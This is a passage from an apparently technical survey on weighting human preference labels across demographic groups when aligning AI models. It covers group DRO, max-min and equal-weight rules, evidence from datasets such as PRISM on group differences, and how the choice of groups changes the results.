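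For preference data, the problem depends on whether the labels conflict. If two groups label the same pair in opposite ways and the prompt doesn't name the group, no model can fit both labels, so the weights keep their effect however large the model is. Adding group names to the prompt removes the conflict and makes a perfect fit possible. Ramesh and colleagues' method is therefore more prone to this problem than a version without names, particularly when the model trains on a small dataset many times. IPO's fixed target doesn't remove the risk, because a large enough model can also hit that target on every training pair.

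Small groups are also at a disadvantage because a model's training performance predicts its performance on new data less reliably for them. In one Waterbirds run, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test examples than on training examples for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each group's training loss, where $n$ is the number of examples in the group. This gave small groups more weight and raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

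### Groups whose labels are hard to predict

A group whose raters disagree or make mistakes has a high raw loss, so an algorithm that raises the weights of high-loss groups will keep increasing that group's weight.

Suppose the prompts name the groups, so the model can predict each group's preferences separately. In the first group 95% of raters prefer $y_1$, and in the second 55% do. Perfect predictions give losses of 0.199 and 0.688. The objective counts only the larger loss, so it reaches its minimum of 0.688 when the model predicts 55% for the second group and as little as 50.3% for the first. Moving the first group's prediction closer to 95% does not improve the objective further.

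In practice, the model would usually learn more than that from the consistent group before the group's weight became negligible. But if both losses were at their lowest values and $\eta$ were 0.1, the divided group's relative weight would still grow by about 5% per draw. Starting from equal weights, the divided group would have 99% of the total weight after 100 draws, even though training could not lower its loss any further.

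*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) found this effect in an experiment with groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups, group DRO trained only on that group. The group of 100, which the method should have protected, had clean labels but got no weight.

Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss, as discussed earlier, also helps here. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) shows that this reduces the worst excess loss from 0.21 to 0.03 in a constructed example with one noisy and one noise-free distribution. In the 90:10 example without names, the same subtraction would move the prediction from 0.50 to 0.56.

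Methods that give more weight to individual high-loss labels, without using recorded groups, have a similar problem. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that one such method mostly selected mislabelled examples. Its remedy gives extra weight only to sets of examples that simple features can identify, because random mistakes rarely form such sets.

Collecting more labels can help if a group's loss is high because it has too few. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) directs human labelling towards preferences that the model captures poorly or that have higher priority, and uses AI-generated labels for the rest. More labels would not help if the group's raters truly disagree, but they would make that disagreement easier to recognise.

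### Improving one group without harming another

Some later methods are designed to help small groups without shifting weight between groups. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* scores each response relative to the rewards of its own preference group. *PAFO* is meant to produce a Pareto improvement over a baseline model, in which at least one group does better and none does worse.

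PAFO combines its specialist reward models, one for each group, into a single model. For each training pair, this model learns from both the rater's label and the preference probability predicted by the specialist for the rater's group. It needs the groups only during training. To score a response, it uses the user's identity and a few of their past choices, so it is still personalised.

Both datasets group simulated users by their preferences, not by demographics. In the first, Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15 of 100 users whose preferences the others share least. In the second, DSP, each of 500 users prefers one of five writing styles, and the minority is the users who prefer any of three styles that each have 5% of users. The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred response.

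| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised model | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, extra minority weight | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

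PAFO improved on the personalised model for both groups in both datasets, but most of the gain over a single reward model came from personalisation, especially in DSP. The combined model did much worse for the minority than the specialists, so it had lost a large part of what they had learned.

The comparison with reweighting is weak. Minority labels were weighted at most 1.3 times as much as majority labels, which raises a 15% minority's share of the total weight only to about 19%. The researchers also chose, among the weights that improved fairness, the one that did best for the majority. Even so, PAFO's advantage for the Personal-LLM minority was five more correct predictions out of 300. The experiments did not include MaxMin-RLHF or the method of Ramesh and colleagues.

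Pareto improvements also depend on the model being able to treat users differently. In the 90:10 example without names, the pooled prediction is 0.83. Raising it towards 0.90 would help A and harm B, and lowering it would do the reverse. Every prediction between 0.20 and 0.90 is Pareto efficient, so the Pareto criterion does not rank the pooled, equal-weight and max-min results.

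## Whether demographic groups differ in their preferences

Group weights can change the result only if the groups prefer different responses. If 60% of every group supports a response, its pooled support, equal-weight support and lowest group support are all 60%. With two groups, shifting weight from one to the other changes a response's score by the weight shifted times the gap in support between them. Raising a minority's weight from 10% to 50% shifts 40% of the weight, so a 5-point gap changes the score by 2 points, which can change which response wins only when two responses are nearly tied.

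A group's average also has to represent its members, which requires them to agree with one another more than with outsiders. If women don't, for example, giving them extra weight increases the influence of some people's opinions without making the assistant suit women in general any better.

### Disagreement between and within groups

For a single pair of responses, the variance of the labels splits into two parts. As before, $p_g$ is the probability that a rater from group $g$ prefers $y_1$, $w_g$ is the group's share of the labels, and $\bar p$ is the overall proportion for $y_1$:

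$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\, p_g(1-p_g)}_{\text{within groups}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,(p_g-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

The variance of a binary preference label is half the probability that two randomly drawn labels disagree, and it can be split into variance within groups and variance between them. Suppose two equally large groups prefer response $y_1$ with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.24 is within groups and 0.01 is between them. So 96% of the variance is within groups, even though the two majorities prefer different responses. Two raters from the same group agree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for two raters from different groups.

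Groups can differ widely even when group membership accounts for a small share of the disagreement. If two equal-sized groups have a between-group share of 10%, one splits roughly 66:34 and the other 34:66. Small groups barely affect this share. In the three-group example, support for R1 ranged from 0.80 in A to 0.20 in C, yet group membership accounts for only 16% of the disagreement, mostly because A has 800 of the 1,000 raters.

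Careless or inconsistent labels lower the between-group share further. Suppose two thirds of one group and one third of the other prefer $y_1$, but everyone picks the response they don't prefer a fifth of the time. The labels then split 60:40 and 40:60, as above. The between-group share is 11% for the real preferences and 4% for the labels.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. When language models answered in people's place, these figures were 60% to 69% for gender roles and up to 67% for banks. Experiments with simulated raters can therefore make groups look far more united than they are.

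### Model rankings in different groups

The best-known evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which also supplied the representative panel described earlier. It contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Most held six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts, and up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. The participant then rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

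The models' rankings depended on where participants came from. One model rose seven places among participants from Africa, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third fell four in the United States. But rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, and between types of conversation. One model did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could choose any topic, while another did the reverse.

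Kirk and colleagues then drew panels from the American participants, let each panel pick its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Panels of 100 white people picked models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than the picks of representative panels of the same size, but suited non-white people less well. No model was the first choice of more than 45% of the people who saw it, though each person compared at most four.

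In a larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in only two countries, the United States and Britain, to talk to two anonymous models at once, out of 28 in all, and choose between them. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and second and tenth in the same age groups in Britain.

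However, ranks can exaggerate differences in preference. Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate many of the lower-ranked models, and a shift of a percentage point or two could move one of these models several places. Their statistical model does estimate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, so the age result is not simply a by-product of young people's politics.

### Reward models and different groups

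In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used PRISM to audit nine existing reward models. They calculated how often each model ranked a pair of responses the same way as the participant, then averaged this agreement within each group. For each of nine attributes, the table shows the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

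| Attribute | Smallest gap of the nine models | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Age | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Education | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

The gaps between religions stand out for their size, but this is probably due in part to noise. Noise widens gaps between groups, just as it lowers an estimated minimum, and the effect is strongest for small groups. PRISM's religious categories include some small ones, such as folk religions. For one reward model, a 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant. For another, the evidence of a difference was much stronger for location, with a gap of 7.3 points, than for religion, with a gap of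 10.0.

Low agreement also has several possible causes. A group's members may prefer responses that the reward model scores lower, or they may choose less consistently. They may also have asked about subjects that reward models handle badly, since Li and colleagues scored agreement on each participant's own prompts. The audit is good evidence that reward models fit some groups' labels better than others', but it doesn't establish that the groups have different values.

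### When groups ask about different things

Two groups with the same preferences on each topic can still differ widely in their overall support for a type of response if they ask about different topics. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of raters prefer the longer of two responses to a health question, and 30% prefer the longer response to a cooking question. Health makes up 20% of group A's questions and 70% of group B's, and the rest are about cooking. Support for longer responses is then 40% in A and 65% in B. With an even mix of topics, it would be 55% in both.

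If long answers about health and short ones about cooking suit both groups, group weights would be pointless. Ordinary pooled training can learn to vary length by topic because the model receives the prompt as input.

Differences in how often groups ask about each topic can also hide a real difference in preferences. Suppose support for longer responses is 0.90 in group A and 0.80 in group B on health questions, and 0.40 in A and 0.30 in B on the other topic. A's support is 10 points higher on both topics, but if 20% of A's questions and 40% of B's are about health, overall support is 0.50 in each group.

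In PRISM, groups chose somewhat different topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted the prompts into 22 topics and tested whether people's identities predicted which ones they raised. About 11% of the estimated effects were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. Women and non-binary people talked about gender more than men did, and older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did. Still, most clusters of similar prompts came from a demographically mixed set of people. One cluster of prompts about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

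PRISM participants disagreed even when their prompts were nearly identical, so topics don't explain all of the disagreement. But each cluster of similar prompts had only a handful of people, too few to show whether these individuals disagreed along demographic lines.

### Raters who judge the same responses

The simplest solution is to show everyone the same prompts and responses. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses on five qualities, for 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a common pool of 1,761, so a participant's background did not influence the topic. All the prompts concerned gender, and the model that wrote the responses had no safety training, so offensive answers were likely.

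Some groups clearly differed, but the differences depended on the quality being rated. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives gave ratings 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants gave ratings 44% higher than White participants did. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly by gender, and toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by politics or ethnicity. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they most likely refer to the odds of a higher rating. A 44% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance to 59%, and an 18% decrease lowers it to 45%.

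Raters within the same group often disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.44 among Black and 0.35 among White participants. Showing that the groups represent their members would also require the alpha for raters from different groups. If that were also about 0.38, knowing that two raters were both women would not help predict whether they agreed.

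The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and repeated this with seven starting models. GPT-4o mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 (3.5 percentage points) lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. Keeping every rating when raters disagreed, instead of only the majority's verdict on each response, reduced toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's and men's ratings.

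Average differences between groups remain after training in this experiment, but the results don't establish that the groups benefit. A single automated judge rated toxicity and emotional awareness, and nobody asked Black participants whether they preferred the model trained on Black participants' ratings.

Several newer datasets also have many people judging the same responses. OpenAI's collective alignment project chose the prompts in advance, and around 17 people judged each one. Hitzig and colleagues measured agreement in this data by counting how often two raters who had compared the same two responses chose the same one. Doing this separately for pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups would directly test whether the groups represent their members. The data would allow this for age or gender, but not for most countries. About a third of participants lived in the United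 States, so a typical prompt has about six American raters and eleven from the other 18 countries combined.

The largest such dataset, Community Alignment from Zhang and colleagues, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The table compares the main designs.

| Data | Who wrote or chose the prompts | Raters per prompt | Where raters live or were born |
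|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Raters | 1 | Born in 75 countries |
| Petrova and colleagues | Raters | 1 | US and UK |
| Ali and colleagues | Researchers | 3.1 on average | US and Germany |
| OpenAI | Researchers | About 17 | 19 countries |
| Community Alignment | Both | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 5 countries |

Shared prompts are little use if developers publish only an average, because a mean cannot be split into disagreement within and between groups. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing every rater's label. It gives the example of HelpSteer2, a dataset that at first contained only the mean of five raters' scores and later added the individual scores.

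### Responses that are too alike

A dataset can also miss differences between groups because the responses people choose from are too similar. If one group wants religious comfort after a bereavement and another wants secular advice, a choice between four secular answers won't reveal that difference.

Zhang and colleagues tested how common this is with a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared responses expressing opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones. Each person saw 20 prompts, so about 5,000 people judged each one. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that stressed economic and physical security over self-expression.

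Asking one model to write four responses representing "diverse values" raised the proportion of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Training towards any of the four values hardly changed the model when it used PRISM's original responses, but with the more varied responses, the trained model beat the original model 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the experiment tests the responses and not the raters. Still, it gives good reason to expect studies based on PRISM to understate differences in values between groups.

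The survey found people with very different values in every country. This result is less certain than it looks from the sample size, because it rests on each person's average over a few choices, only about seven per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. With so few choices, someone choosing at random would often look distinctly traditional or secular. The survey's main strength is the number of people who answered each prompt, which would allow a precise estimate of how much disagreement is within countries and how much is between them.

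### Predicting a person's label from their group

If members of a demographic group shared preferences, knowing a rater's demographics should help predict their labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, named after the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 Americans who had judged whether online comments were toxic. The basic model learned each rater's habits separately. The researchers added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation, then compared it with one shared by randomly assigned groups of the same sizes.

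Real demographic groups did no better than random ones. For women, the score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups, on a scale where 100 is perfect. But the basic model already accounted for how each person tended to label, so the test measured only what demographics add to a person's own record.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on raters who were not in the training data. It combined five datasets on qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters. For new raters, adding age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved predictions.

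Demographics helped the model a little with raters it had already seen. Most of the gain came from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the dataset, so the model was using the combination to identify individual raters. The gain disappeared where many raters had the same attributes. Giving the model an identification number for each rater helped much more.

*Beyond Demographics* mentions conflicting 2023 work by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which raters' demographics improved predictions and their identification numbers made them worse. Demographic effects also tend to be larger when the text concerns the group itself, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic comments. All the raters in both sets of experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues were American, so the results provide little evidence about differences between countries.

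PRISM, which contains preference labels rather than toxicity or politeness labels, shows a similar pattern. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, predicted which response each participant would choose in conversations left out of training. The most useful kind of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of what people like in general.

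For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned after two years to compare models in new conversations, without knowing which model was which. They preferred a model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings to one given only a description of the user, and it made little difference whether that description contained demographics alone or a summary of the person's past preferences. A model adapted to each participant's own ratings did only marginally better than the pooled model, but it had little data to adapt to, with a median of six conversations per person. A group supplies far more data than one person, so training for groups could in principle do better if their members have enough in common.

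Poor prediction of individual preferences doesn't rule out using group weights, because groups can differ in average support even when knowing someone's group doesn't improve the prediction. If 75% of one group and 60% of another prefer $y_1$, the best guess for any member of either group is $y_1$, but the 15-point gap still affects every rule that compares average support. The prediction studies do show, however, that a group's average is a poor guide to a particular member's preference.

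### Small differences that recur

A difference between groups that is too small to notice on one prompt can become obvious over many. Suppose two groups split 55:45 and 45:55 on each of 100 unrelated questions. Guessing someone's group from a single answer is right 55% of the time, but guessing from all 100 is right about 84%.

Taken together, people's values seem to differ enough between countries to help predict where they are from. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to guess a person's country from their survey answers, using data from 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. When a language model turned the answers into realistic prompts with preferred and rejected responses, the classifier was still right 78.0% of the time. The researchers chose the five countries for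 their diversity, so it would presumably be harder to distinguish Belgium from the Netherlands, or age groups within one country.

Whether such differences matter to individuals depends on something that group averages don't reveal. Suppose an assistant always gives the response that the majority group prefers. On each of 1,000 prompts, 55% of the majority and 45% of the minority like the result. Here are two ways this could happen:

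- **Different people disagree each time.** Each member of the minority gets the response they prefer about 450 times, give or take 16, and each member of the majority about 550 times. Nearly everyone in the minority is worse served than nearly everyone in the majority, so a group weight corrects a disadvantage that its members share.
- **The same people disagree each time.** In the minority, 45% of people always get what they want and the rest never do. The majority has the same two factions in slightly different proportions. The real division runs across both groups, and weighting by demographics is a clumsy way to deal with it. Groups inferred from people's labels would fit better.

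Real raters fall somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between individuals in how much they valued certain features, especially length. Asking raters about such tastes is better than inferring them from demographics. Participants who had complained about long answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

Current evidence suggests that demographics poorly predict what people want from most answers. Group weights are easier to justify on subjects that concern the group directly, such as gender or religion, and between countries with very different values. Using the same weights for every prompt fits this pattern badly, because it changes each group's influence as much on recipes and travel, where the groups may not differ, as on religious practice, where they may. A developer with several raters per prompt could check each subject separately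 and apply group weights only where raters agree more often with members of their own group than with raters from other groups.

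## How the division into groups changes the result

Both rules require a list of groups, and the choice of list can matter as much as the choice of rule. In the three-group example, grouping the same labels differently can make either rule select any of the three responses.

### Splitting and merging

The table shows five ways to divide the same 1,000 raters. In the last row, A is split into two halves. Support for R3 is 0.80 in one half and 0.20 in the other, but both halves support R1 at 0.80 and R2 at 0.60.

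| Division | Equal-weight scores of R1, R2, R3 | Choice | Lowest support for R1, R2, R3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.467, 0.533, 0.50 | R2 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | R3 |
| A split into three identical parts | 0.60, 0.56, 0.50 | R1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | R3 |
| C split into two identical parts | 0.40, 0.475, 0.50 | R3 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | R3 |
| B and C merged | 0.575, 0.60, 0.50 | R2 | 0.35, 0.60, 0.50 | R2 |
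| A split into halves that differ on R3 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.50 | R1 and R2 tie | 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 | R2 |

Pooling selects R1, with 0.71, however the developer divides the raters, because it doesn't use the groups. The equal-weight and max-min rules would also select R1 if the developer shuffled the raters into new groups that each had the same mix of people from A, B and C.

Equal weighting reacts even to a split into identical parts. If a group with support $s$ becomes $k$ identical groups, and there were $G$ groups before, the response's score becomes

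$$\frac{k\,s + \text{sum of the other groups' support}}{G + k - 1},$$

which moves towards $s$ as $k$ grows. Splitting A in two makes R1 and R2 tie, and any further identical split puts R1 ahead. The product rule that Polis uses has the same weakness, although A would need four parts before R1 overtook R2. Population weighting doesn't, provided that the parts share the original group's weight.

Under max-min, splitting a group can change the result only if its parts differ in their support for a response. A group's support is the average of its parts' support, so at least one part is no higher than the whole. Splitting can therefore lower a response's minimum support but never raise it, and the reverse holds for merging. In small samples, though, noise can lower the estimated minimum even when the parts have the same true support. Someone who wants to block a response would try to get its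 opponents listed as a separate group, and someone who wants to save it would try to get them merged into a larger one.

Lopsided divisions can easily arise by accident. If a registration form lists Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians separately but puts all Muslims together, equal weighting gives Christians three times the influence of Muslims. Merging groups can also hide who is in them. Kirk and colleagues report that one or two countries of birth dominate most regions outside Europe in PRISM. A weight for one of these regions therefore goes mainly to people from those countries.

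### Cloned candidates and cloned groups

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem, in which adding a similar candidate can change who wins. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, begins with his own campaign for class treasurer at age 12. His only opponent was Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

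Tideman calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from that set, or whether a particular candidate outside it wins. Voting for a single favourite fails this test because clones split their supporters' votes. The Borda count also fails, but because clones can help a candidate, who gains points when a slightly less popular copy joins the ballot.

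Cloned groups under equal weights are more like the Borda case, because each new group gets a full share of the weight. For example, the Soviet Union in effect had three votes in the United Nations General Assembly from 1945, because two of its republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia, had their own seats. Wu and Bodhwani similarly point out that when a language model combines several perspectives, splitting one of them in two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed.

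Splitting a group into several similar ones does not change the result of pooled training, but adding near-copies of a response can. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that such copies can substantially change the rewards that the standard method learns. They propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In a case study with language models as raters, extra copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

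Developers could try a similar fix for groups. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) studies ways to make similar items share weight, so that adding a copy brings little or no extra influence. If the three identical parts of A shared one group's weight, the equal-weight rule would choose R2 again.

The difficulty is deciding what makes two groups similar. If similarity means having the same preferences, two separate religious communities would lose influence because they agree with each other. That conflicts with the main argument for equal weights, that each community has its own claim. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises a related objection about AI benchmarks, which is that evaluators lose a way to mark some tasks as more important if copies of a task make no difference.

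Max-min needs no such correction. It can be seen as a game in which the developer picks a response and an opponent then picks the group weights that make it score worst. A second copy of a group gives the opponent no new way to lower the score. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) uses a game of this type to compare AI agents across tasks, so redundant tasks don't bias the comparison. It also warns that the method takes the choice of weights away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer different ones.

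### People who belong to several groups

So far each rater has belonged to one group, but a real person has an age, a sex, a religion and a country. Weights for different attributes can conflict. Suppose 1,000 raters divide as follows:

| | Religious | Secular | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Men | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Giving men and women equal total weight makes each woman count four times as much as each man, and giving religious and secular raters equal total weight makes each religious rater count four times as much as each secular one. A religious man therefore gets a low weight from the first calculation and a high weight from the second. Neither averaging the two sets of weights nor multiplying them gives both attributes the intended 50:50 balance. Averaging gives women 46% of the total weight, and multiplying gives them 75%.

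Averaging the support of every listed group doesn't work well either. If the list has two sexes and five religions, religion gets five sevenths of the weight, which is the splitting problem again. Wu and Bodhwani note that the usual formula, a weighted sum of group results, requires groups that don't overlap.

Developers have three main options:

- **Use intersections.** Each combination of attributes, such as religious women, becomes a group of its own. This removes the overlap but requires enough raters in every combination.
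- **Match the totals by raking.** Developers scale the weights until the sexes balance, then scale them until the religious and secular totals balance, which upsets the first balance slightly, and repeat until both hold. This requires each rater's attributes and a target for each category, but no targets for combinations.
- **Take the minimum over all listed groups.** A rater simply counts towards the support of every group they belong to. This requires enough raters in each listed group, however few there are in each combination, but it works only for max-min.

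In the example, raking gives women half the total weight and religious people half. But religious women and secular men each get 45% of the total, while religious men and secular women get only 5% each. Giving each of the four combinations 25% would make the result considerably less precise. By Kish's formula, the 1,000 raters would be equivalent to about 278 equally weighted ones, compared with 604 after raking.

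### How quickly intersections run out of raters

The number of combinations multiplies with each attribute. The table assumes that raters are spread evenly, which is optimistic.

| Attributes (number of categories) | Combinations | Raters in each, out of 1,500 | Total needed for 50 in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2) and age (3) | 6 | 250 | 300 |
| Adding ethnicity (5) | 30 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Adding religion (5) | 150 | 10 | 7,500 |
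| Adding education (3) | 450 | 3.3 | 22,500 |
| Adding country (10) | 4,500 | 0.3 | 225,000 |

Taking the minimum over the listed groups instead would involve 28 groups, the sum of the categories, because it doesn't multiply them.

Dividing a sample by even one attribute can leave very few people in some groups. Kirk and colleagues report that the 530 people who returned for PRISM-X were born in 52 countries. Of these people, 114 were born in Britain and 109 in the United States, but 42 of the countries had only 119 people between them, an average of fewer than three each. Chile had 32, the fourth-highest number, and dividing those by two sexes and three age bands would leave about five people in each combination.

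To fill each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 23 to 25 raters per combination for *Whose View of Safety?*. The raters judged how harmful AI-generated images were. At $22.50 per person, their pay alone would have come to about $16,000. After attention checks, 637 raters remained, or about 21 per combination. Each person rated only about 50 of the 1,000 images, so a typical image had roughly one rating from each combination. That is enough to compare the groups over many images, but too few to estimate a group's support for a single one. The researchers used only two genders because they could not recruit enough people for more.

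They also tested whether members of the narrower groups agreed more with one another. They divided agreement within a group by agreement between its members and everyone else, so an index above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The index was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.04 for raters aged 18 to 27, but 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. This is good evidence that a combination of attributes can define a more meaningful group than either attribute alone.

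This does not always hold, though. Of the 31 combinations of two attributes, eight scored below 1, and only two scored significantly above 1 after correction for multiple tests. Latino and East Asian raters aged 44 and over scored 0.83. Rastogi and colleagues had also chosen images that earlier raters had disagreed about, and judging harm in images may differ from choosing between an assistant's responses.

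The multilevel regression described earlier can help with combinations that have few raters by drawing on data from larger groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) applied such models to 1,340 chatbot conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people from the United States and India. Combinations of race, gender and age played a major part in how people rated safety, so adding up separate effects for each attribute would have missed some of the differences.

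Wu and Bodhwani warn that finer groups can also make differences appear that don't exist. They recommend reporting the number of raters in each demographic combination, with the uncertainty of each estimate, and comparing coarse and fine groups on the same questions. Questions on which groups agree are another useful check, because a model that predicts disagreement on them is exaggerating the differences. They also point out that a dataset may record every rater's age, sex and religion and still have too few people in some combinations to study them, such as only two young Buddhist women.

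### Fairness gerrymandering

Checking each attribute separately can miss poor results for a group defined by a combination of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that gives positive results only to Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, then men, women, Black people and white people each get positive results half the time, but Black women and white men never do.

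The same thing can happen with support. Suppose religious women, secular women, religious men and secular men are equally numerous, and support for response P is as follows:

| Support for P | Religious | Secular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Men | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Response Q has support of 0.45 in every combination of gender and religiosity. Max-min over women, men, religious people and secular people selects P, whose lowest support in any of these groups is 0.50, compared with 0.45 for Q. Max-min over the four combinations selects Q instead, because P's lowest support is then only 0.10. Raking would not reveal the problem either, because both attributes are already balanced.

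This can happen without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard training methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up in which common fairness methods often met their targets for single attributes while treating combinations of attributes very unequally. Those studies concern classifiers, and preference training has no comparable audit, but a max-min rule gives a developer no more reason than those methods do to protect a combination that isn't listed as a group.

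Requiring fairness to every possible subgroup is too demanding. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of everyone it misclassifies. Similarly, any response without unanimous support has no support among the raters who rejected it. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that fairly simple rules can define from recorded attributes. There can be very many such groups, but a random set of dissatisfied people is seldom one of them.

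One way to handle a long list of groups is a game in which two algorithms take turns. The auditor searches for the group that the current classifier treats worst, and the learner adjusts the classifier to treat that group better. Finding that group is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods can often do it. In one test, the approach approximately equalised error rates across all groups that a weighted sum of 18 attributes could define. For an assistant, an auditor could try to predict from demographics which raters prefer the baseline, and so find a badly served combination of attributes that nobody had thought to list.

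Kearns and colleagues also allow larger disparities for smaller groups, which max-min doesn't. They multiply a group's disparity by its share of the population and limit the product. With a limit of 0.01, a group with half the population can differ from the average by 2 percentage points, and a group with 5% can differ by 20. This avoids fitting noise, but it protects the smallest groups least.

Adding more groups requires relatively little extra data if the new groups are no smaller than the existing ones. Under that condition, the guarantee that Brodkey and colleagues prove for overlapping groups requires roughly twice as many comparisons for 1,000 groups as for 10.

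### Who decides which groups count

Rawls had the same difficulty with his max-min principle. *Who are the least advantaged?* recounts that he called defining the least fortunate group the serious difficulty. He suggested defining the group as people with less than half the median income and wealth, or as those with less than the average unskilled worker, and accepted that some arbitrariness was unavoidable. Rawls could rank people by income and wealth, but an AI developer also has to decide which attributes matter.

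*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) makes the point that being able to carry out a rule doesn't give anyone the right to choose it. The paper is about AI systems that recommend one option to several people, but the point applies equally to the list of groups. A developer has a conflict of interest because it can try several lists and keep the one that selects the response it already preferred. There are four main alternatives to leaving the choice to the developer.

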